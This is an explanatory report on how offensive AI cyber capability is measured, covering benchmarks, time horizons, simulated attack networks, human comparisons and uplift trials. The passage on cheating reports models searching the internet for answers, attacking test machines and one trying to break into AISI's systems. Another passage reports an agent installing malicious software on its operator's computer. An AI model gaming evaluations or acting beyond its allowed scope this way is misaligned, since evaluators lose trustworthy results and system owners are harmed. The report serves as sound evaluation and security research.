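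These labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict difficulty from things like the system's complexity and how closely security researchers have already studied it, and it therefore recommends looking at results across the whole suite. Failures are also harder to interpret than in capture the flag, where a solution certainly exists. A model that makes no progress in hacking an up-to-date phone may be a poor hacker, or the phone may have no flaw that anyone could exploit from that starting position.

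The successes are stronger evidence than a solved puzzle because people use these products. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one that let it run commands on a server through a popular database program. Another let it run code in a common browser, but only because the sandbox, which stops a hacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, was switched off for the test. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular concluded that the model could not yet break into fully hardened targets. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results do not describe its current best model.

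Irregular also updates FrontierCyber as products change, which makes it a poor record of long-term progress. A zero-day becomes a known flaw once somebody reports it, which makes the challenge easier. Irregular compares only models that it has run on the same version of the test at the same time.

### Time horizons

A success rate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Adding twenty easy tasks would raise every model's score without any model getting better. Time horizons avoid this by measuring each task by the hours an expert needs to complete it.

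Testers first find out how long each task takes people. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Testers then run the model on every task and fit a curve to its success rates, which generally fall as the tasks get longer. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate.

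Researchers often model the chance of success with a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls with length. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at 50% but one hour at 80%, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

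AISI also measures how fast the horizon of the best models is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

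The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But small differences in doubling time have large effects on a forecast. If the best model has an 80% horizon of two hours, it needs 4.32 doublings to reach 40 hours, a full working week. That would take about 35 months at eight months per doubling, but about 20 months at 4.7.

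The starting point matters just as much. The frontier in mid-2026 was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it at about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about three months. The table shows how long the best model would take to reach 40 hours under each assumption.

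| Doubling time | Starting from 2 hours | Starting from 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 35 months | 12 months |
| 4.7 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 13 months | 5 months |

The answer ranges from five months to nearly three years, and every version assumes that growth stays exponential. AISI's suite also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is already an extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the smaller budget, so the suite has no tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. The direction of the trend is much better established than any date people derive from it.

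### What makes a score too high or too low

Contamination can inflate a score, because a model that saw a flaw and its exploit during training may be remembering the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. It therefore built a version from newer flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026. The model's score fell to 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may have come from the new flaws being harder, but a perfect score on old flaws is clearly a poor guide to performance on new ones. AISI and Irregular keep many of their tasks private to avoid contamination.

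Tests with small token budgets are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but they underestimate what an attacker could get out of a model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave recent models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost more. Even so, runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal with a worthwhile target could easily pay.

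Scores also depend on the harness, and one study that seems to contradict the high scores is largely about this effect. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five realistic web applications with 118 known flaws. The models could use the applications but could not read their source code. They found only 4–8% of the flaws when simply told to look for vulnerabilities, and 10–19% when given professional testing tools. Detection within each type of flaw rose above 50% when the researchers built agents that followed a penetration tester's method, with a separate procedure for each type.

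The figures are low partly because the study scored models on finding every flaw, whereas a capture-the-flag task requires only one way in. Finding 4–8% of 118 flaws still means finding roughly five to nine, which could be enough for an attacker but would be a poor result for a company that wanted its website checked. Safeguards also affected the results, because GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three runs out of five. The study did not include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the two models that had beaten AISI's trend.

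Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialised models, but they have an interest in that conclusion because they build such models and tested two of their own. Their evidence supports a guiding method better than it supports a specialised model, because they also ran the same method on Claude and Gemini. An attacker who knows how to test a website could therefore get much more out of an ordinary frontier model than somebody who just tells it to hack. The study also found that models report flaws in harmless code, a weakness that flag-based tests miss. In a separate test on code samples, about half of them harmless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each called about 69% vulnerable. Such false alarms waste a defender's time but matter less to an attacker, who can try each supposed flaw and drop the ones that fail.

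Models can also reach the flag by cheating. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked the computer running the test. One model, given a task that AISI had made impossible by mistake, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, setting off a security alert.

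These figures count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they do not mean that up to 14% of the reported successes are false. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing scores, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has gone undetected. Asking the models would not replace this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating still matters for other testers' results, particularly if they check only whether the model returned the flag. It is also awkward to deduct cheating from a hacking score, because breaking into the test system itself takes hacking skill.

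### From one task to a whole attack

A test on a single task leaves out much of what an intruder has to do. The model starts with a target, a definition of success and, usually, the information that a solution exists. It does not have to choose a victim or work out which machines on a network are worth attention. In December 2025 Irregular found that models were good at individual steps, such as choosing the next command, but had trouble following a plan, keeping track of what they had found on a network and recovering from dead ends. Testers have since turned to whole networks, as in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

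A high score on single tasks may not carry over to an attack with many steps. If an attack has ten steps and the model has an 80% chance of success at each, it gets through all ten without a failure only 11% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance, its overall success rate rises to 66%. Much therefore depends on how many attempts the model can make before defenders notice, and evading detection is the skill on which single-task tests have shown the least progress. Irregular reports that in its own set of short challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model.

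## Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine separate hacking skills into a whole attack. A capture-the-flag task usually involves one machine with one weakness, but a range has many machines, and the model has to work out the steps to a distant goal, such as control of a particular server. It may find a password that works only on a server it discovers two hours later, and it has to remember to try it there. It may also spend a long time on a machine that doesn't help it reach the goal, and has to decide when to give up. It can even set itself back, for instance by crashing the machine it was working from.

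Attacks on ranges also take much longer than puzzles. AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, hundreds of times more text than they can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's harness handles this by replacing older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. The model loses any information it leaves out of the summary unless it finds it again. The harness notifies the model when it has reached the final goal, but gives it no hints along the way.

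### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company network with weak defences. According to The Decoder, it has about 20 machines in four separate sections, or subnets, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The designers built in a route to the goal and divided it into 32 steps, so AISI can also score a model that completes only part of the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in from outside.

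In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 was two of ten, according to gentic.news. In May AISI reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer saved version of Mythos Preview.

The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes this range as a simulated industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs equipment such as pumps and valves.

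Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The results therefore don't show how much better the newer checkpoint was on The Last Ones, or whether GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint differed.

Completion counts can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, counting any retries. It needs a 96.3% chance at each step to finish the range 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the completion rate. The steps surely differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a slightly better model can manage a range that seems impossible for another.

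Larger token budgets improve results, as they do on single tasks. AISI found that models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, and expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed budget increasingly understate what new models can do, because new models make better use of large budgets.

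GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, later achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. But the simulated network had a planted attack route and no active defences. AISI said in May that its evidence did not show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

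### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to test models on a better-protected network. It simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has three Windows domains, for the main company, network management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that blocks suspicious activity on each machine, and a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts.

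Zero Energy's designers left no deliberate way in, so nobody knew beforehand whether a route to the goal existed, whereas a model attempting The Last Ones could count on there being a solution. A model that reached the goal in Zero Energy had therefore found something the designers and reviewers had missed.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no username or password. AISI told the model to take over the administrator account of the research domain and gave it no other guidance.

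| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median solve used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allowed for a single attempt at The Last Ones. $168 would pay for less than three and a half hours of a human expert's work at the rate the Illinois researchers used, $50 an hour.

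Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. The gap was much smaller in Irregular's short network-attack challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the best model on The Last Ones. AISI notes that it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

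AISI was particularly struck that the Astra models got in by doing "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level OpenAI defines partly by the ability to devise novel attacks on hardened targets.

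People spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, not attacking it. Some coverage said a model had done in five hours what had taken people five months, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building it. Five hours was also the best of twelve runs, and the median was almost three times as long. To compare the models with people, AISI would have to time human experts working toward the same goal from the same starting point.

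The five months show how quickly such tests become too easy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the result.

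### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. That is appropriate for measuring ability, but the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. The result is still a reason to worry about anyone who obtains the model without its safeguards or gets around them.

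The machines on the Zero Energy range had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder, which made success more likely. The median attack took 15 hours, which would give a real security team time to notice it, and a model that experiments on unfamiliar services probably leaves traces. The 12 successes therefore can't be used to estimate the model's chances against a network with a security team on duty.

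A configuration mistake also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore overstates how well they can break in from outside. It is better evidence of what they can do once inside, which is also where The Last Ones begins. Real networks contain such mistakes too, but AISI has not yet shown that either model could take over Zero Energy if the network worked as intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

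The network's small size and simplicity could have made the task easier or harder. The models had fewer machines to explore and less irrelevant information to sort through. But they had fewer opportunities, because Zero Energy has no real users to trick, no cloud services and few of the old files and accounts that build up over years. The intruder at the kitchen-equipment company found its administrator's password in an old script in a shared folder. A newly built network is less likely to contain such a script. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services, so the range also leaves out much of what an attacker today would have to understand.

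The lack of internet access probably made the attack harder, since a real attacker could look up technical documents, download tools and search for published exploits. It also made the result more trustworthy, because models in some of AISI's earlier tests had cheated by searching the internet for answers.

Zorz reports several other limits, two of which made the network easier to attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards, though many real networks are further behind. The test's goal was narrow. A model that controls an administrator account could go on to steal research or shut down machines, but the test did not require it to do so or to stay hidden afterwards.

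AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable of AISI's methods, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model might have improved its performance. But the target was easier in several ways than a well-run company network, so the same models could do worse on a network with a working security team and no configuration mistake.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

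The US defence and technology contractor Booz Allen ran a separate range test, the Cyber Weapon Index, in 2026. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) covers 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. Each model controlled an attacker's computer and issued one command at a time, with no extra software to help it plan or keep notes. Booz Allen checked each model's results against network traffic and security logs, so a model could not earn points by falsely claiming success.

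The index is the average of two scores. One measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from surveying the network to controlling it, with and without a stolen employee login. The other measures how well it finds flaws in software without the source code. Booz Allen tested this on a small program with a planted flaw and on a large software component of a widely used type, which had a real, previously unknown flaw.

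Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt when it had a stolen login, and it was the only model to do so without one. But about two-thirds of the models reliably gained some access from outside, which suggests that the later stages separate the best models from the rest.

The combined score can hide how good a model is at intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 because it was better at finding flaws, although Muse Spark got further into the network. The account of the flaw-finding test is also hard to follow, because Booz Allen writes that models of all kinds did almost perfectly on the planted flaw but gives eight of the 18 models a flaw-finding score of zero in its ranking.

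The index and The Last Ones also rank the leading models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Mythos 5 on AISI's range but scored far below Mythos on Booz Allen's. Differences between the networks or the lack of a harness could explain this. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 points on its own, but in a further test, Booz Allen gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness and found that it rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* highlighted this result. An attacker would use a harness, so a model's rank without one is a poor measure of the danger it poses.

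Safeguards affected the scores too. When Booz Allen told models to avoid detection, OpenAI's general model refused, while a version for cybersecurity work carried out the same task. A low score may therefore reflect a model's refusal to attack rather than a lack of ability.

By 28 October Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models and reported that three could carry out a whole intrusion on their own, up from one eight weeks earlier. Since the October list includes 12 new models, the increase reflects both new releases and wider testing. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack, so their rankings are weak evidence of their ability.

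Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers. The company also works for the US government, and its report urges the government to speed up its use of AI for both attack and defence. These interests are a reason for caution about the report's more dramatic language and its September forecast that most models would be able to complete an intrusion within six months. The central finding is easier to believe because AISI, which has nothing to sell, had already seen models complete whole attacks on its own ranges.

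### Adding active defenders

A range with active defenders would show whether a model can finish an attack before somebody stops it. The defenders could disconnect a machine the model was using, change a password it had stolen, or plant a fake password that would reveal its location when used. The model would then have to balance speed against stealth, which it can ignore in a range without defenders. Testers could measure how long the model went unnoticed, how often it reached its goal before losing access, and whether it could get back in.

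This may be much harder for current models, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection in Irregular's tests. A model could therefore improve greatly on ranges like Zero Energy without becoming much more dangerous to a company that monitors its network well. AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences to its ranges.

Such a test would also need human attackers for comparison. Defenders who know that an attack is coming are more alert than usual, so even a skilled human intruder might fail against them. If the same defenders faced both models and people without knowing which was which, testers could tell whether a model failed because of its own limits or because the defence was strong.

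Booz Allen has tested a set of "counter-AI playbooks" for active defence, which use deception and other methods to give defenders more time and cause an AI attacker to make mistakes. It reports that these reduced attackers' success by more than 95%. The report omits the models' names, the number of attempts and any definition of success, and Booz Allen sells this type of defence. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well such methods work in general, particularly against attackers who expect the deception and prepare their models for it.

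Even a reduction of that size would protect some organisations much better than others. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 100% to 5%, and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. An attacker who tried 20 similar companies would spend $3,360 and have a 64% chance of getting into at least one. A criminal who doesn't mind which company they get into might accept those odds, but a spy who needs one particular company's research can't spread the attempts across companies, and each failure could alert the defenders.

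## Direct comparisons with human hackers

To show that a model hacks better than people, testers have to give both the same targets, similar tools and the same amount of time. The people also need a reason to try hard, such as prize money, because a professional on a flat fee may stop after a few good finds. And the testers have to know how skilled those people are.

A model that beats every participant in a study may still be far worse than the best hackers. If one professional in a thousand is elite, a study that recruits ten professionals at random has only about a 1% chance of including an elite hacker. Large contests attract more top players, but they also attract thousands of beginners, so a merely competent entrant can place in a high percentile.

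### Ten professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison so far is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which used a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for flaws in the network. They ran AI agents on the same network, with the same kind of attack computer and the same student-level login.

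In Lin and colleagues' own harness, ARTEMIS, a supervisor model gives jobs to other agents working in parallel. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and another used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours.

Each valid flaw earned between one and eight points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a few points instead of earning credit for exploitation. The table shows five of the participants.

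| Entrant | Valid reports | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Its rank does not depend much on the formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The GPT-5 version came seventh and beat five people, but GPT-5 beat only two when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the harness mattered a great deal.

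The mixed version, which nearly won, cost $59 an hour, while the GPT-5 version cost $18. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a human tester at $60 an hour, based on the average US penetration tester's salary. The fee they paid their own participants came to about $200 an hour, much more than either version cost.

ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. Eight of the ten people submitted nothing invalid, but ARTEMIS sometimes misread what it saw. In one case it reported a successful login because the server had returned a normal page, but that page was the login page again. Because ARTEMIS struggled with graphical screens, it missed a way to control a Windows machine that eight of the ten people found. The people gave up on an old server that modern browsers refused to load, but ARTEMIS broke into it, helped by its reliance on text commands.

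When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests it had more trouble noticing promising leads than carrying out the attacks.

These were strong professionals, though probably not the world's best. Four had found critical flaws in applications with at least 500,000 users, but none rated their overall hacking skill above eight out of ten, where ten meant a global expert. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The winner had explored the university's public systems before the official start, and Lin and colleagues designed a second version of their harness after studying how the second-best human worked. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The study is good evidence that a 2025 model in a good harness could match competent professionals at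 finding flaws, but ten people are too few for the exact ranking to mean much.

### Contests with thousands of players

Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, entered AI agents in two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the results. In the first contest, 403 teams registered to solve 20 puzzles in 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and the best finished 20th. That put it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one puzzle.

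The organisers chose puzzles that suited AI, in cryptography and reverse engineering, which an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They aimed for a difficulty at which an earlier agent would solve about half. The puzzles were too easy to separate the best entrants, so speed decided much of the ranking. The best agent was sixth in the first three hours, before its developers paused it, according to their own paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Petrov and Volkov were impressed that the top human teams kept up with the agents. Players on those teams attributed their speed to years of practice with similar puzzles.

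The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder for the agents. The best one solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th out of 8,129 registered teams, ahead of about 90% of them. But more than half of the registered teams solved nothing, and among those that solved at least one challenge, the agent was only in the top 21%.

From this contest, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, counted as the time a median participant took from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag, which can include meals and sleep. By mid-2026, AISI estimated a horizon of about 14 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models with a large budget. AISI used different tasks and measured them against experts, so the two estimates can't be combined into a growth rate, but the performance of models from March 2025 is clearly a poor guide to what current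 models can do.

claw-stack reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that its AI team ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th out of 362 teams. This is the builder's own account, and the standard of the other teams is unclear.

NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in November 2025, had 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 human-only teams, according to Mitchell (2026), *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams, but the only team that solved all 36 challenges was human-only. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

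Reports differ on which teams gained most from AI at NeuroGrid. Help Net Security reports that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Mitchell reports gains in the number of tasks completed in a given time of up to 1.4 times overall and up to 4.1 times among elite teams. These are different measures, and neither isolates the effect of AI, because teams were not randomly assigned to use it. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. In a 2026 contest by the same organiser, Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, compared with 33 of the top 100.

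### Ten minutes against twelve hours

GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert would need about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. The model was therefore about 70 times faster.

The task involved two programs, one of which ran on an imaginary computer with its own undocumented instructions. The model had to work out what the instructions meant, write a tool to translate the program into readable form, and deduce a password from it. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* adds that the human expert had professional tools.

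One such task shows that a model can do some difficult expert work faster than any person could, but not that GPT-5.5 is 70 times faster at hacking in general. People repeat this example because the gap is so large. On a different task, the gap might be small or the model might fail. The AI Security Institute notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. This task required reading unfamiliar code and writing small programs, which are among the things language models do best. The model also had everything it needed from the start, whereas an intruder on a real network may spend hours waiting for a scan to finish or an employee to log in.

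### Elite contests

Language models have changed ordinary capture-the-flag contests so much that some organisers no longer want players to use them. LakeCTF bans them entirely in *The no-LLM policy*, arguing that the best way to win had become improving one's AI agents instead of learning to hack. The security firm OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that models let weak players do nearly as well as good ones, and that results now rise sharply with skill only among the very best players.

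In April 2026, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI could not solve most of the challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON's, without human help. That was before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol or either of the Astra models. In July, an AI agent came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a leading South Korean contest, according to 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026).

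Blue Water, a team combining members of six existing teams, won the DEF CON final in August 2026 with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine students and researchers on the winning team. For three days, players attacked their rivals' systems while defending their own. The final did not settle whether a model could beat the best teams, because the scores don't show how much of the work the teams gave to AI or how a model would have done alone.

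Pwn2Own is a closer match to what elite attackers do. Contestants develop exploits for fully updated versions of widely used products and demonstrate them live, according to Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest. At the Berlin event in May 2026, contestants used 47 zero-days and won $1,298,250, including $505,000 for the winning team, DEVCORE (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The October event in Ireland produced 98 zero-days and paid out $1,262,000 (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

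Neither event tested an autonomous model against the human contestants, some of whom may have used models themselves. The closest substitute is Irregular's test on real products, in which GPT-6 Astra found zero-days but solved none of the challenges labelled elite. That test had no human comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those challenges DEVCORE would have solved.

In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, against ten student teams of eight people. The agents had little human help and had to protect a network from professional attackers. They came seventh out of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The comparison was slightly uneven, because two attackers who relied heavily on AI concentrated on the agents while their colleagues attacked the students.

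In the same contest, agents could be both useful to experienced attackers and erratic. While one attacker was out buying lunch, an agent noticed that a team had installed new software, broke in with the default password and shared the password with the other agents. Another attacker's agent began installing malicious software on the attacker's own computer to learn what the software did.

### How much a model helps a person

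An uplift trial gives some people access to a model, withholds it from others, and compares how well they do. Unlike contests such as NeuroGrid, these trials assign access at random, so the stronger hackers cannot all choose to use AI.

RAND ran the largest such trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attack chains. RAND gave about half of them access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

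Aguirre and colleagues found little statistically significant uplift from access to AI. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Safeguards may have reduced the benefit, since models refused requests from half of the participants with AI.

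The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If it had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and between a third and a half of them finished the easiest chain, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points. A measured uplift of 18 points could then reflect anything from no effect to a true uplift of nearly 40 points.

The results were also out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In a follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. RAND had given the human participants eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and intervened only when a program got stuck.

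No novices took part in the follow-up, so it did not measure uplift directly. But the change from chatbots to agents probably explains much of the difference. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, whereas an agent does all of this itself. Trials of people using chatbots can therefore greatly underestimate what a novice could do by starting an agent.

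A smaller trial from November 2026, *Beyond Automation*, did give some participants an agent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each participant then had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated network.

| Result | With the model | Without it |
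|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings inside the network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. The model more than doubled the average score and cost only about 5% of the $150 that each participant received. But the highest individual score came from someone without it.

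People also affected how far the model got. When Yu and colleagues ran the same model alone, it scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but never got past the outer part of the network. It kept attacking one website, whereas one successful participant told the model to leave that site and try another target. However, this was a single run, and the model was less capable than the best available in November.

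Working with the same model made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 participants who got inside the network with its help, 12 used the same entry point. Two people without the model got in through a different device, a route that none of the assisted participants managed to use. This helps defenders slightly, because they might be able to use the same model to find the routes that most attackers who use it will take.

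The model also made people less careful about their targets. Fifteen of the 20 participants with the model attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without it. A criminal would not care about permission, but attacking unnecessary machines gives defenders more chances to notice the intrusion.

This is good evidence that an agent helps people who already know some hacking, at least on one undefended practice network. Neither trial had defenders trying to stop the attacks, and no good controlled trial has yet measured how much the best models of late 2026 help novices or elite hackers.

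### Where models stand against each human standard

The table uses the direct comparisons above to measure models working alone against the three human standards. It gives dates for results that newer models may have surpassed.

| Human standard | Speed | Cost | Breadth | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical professional | Ahead | Ahead | Level (2025) | Ahead |
| Best individual | Untested | Untested | Untested | Behind (2025) |
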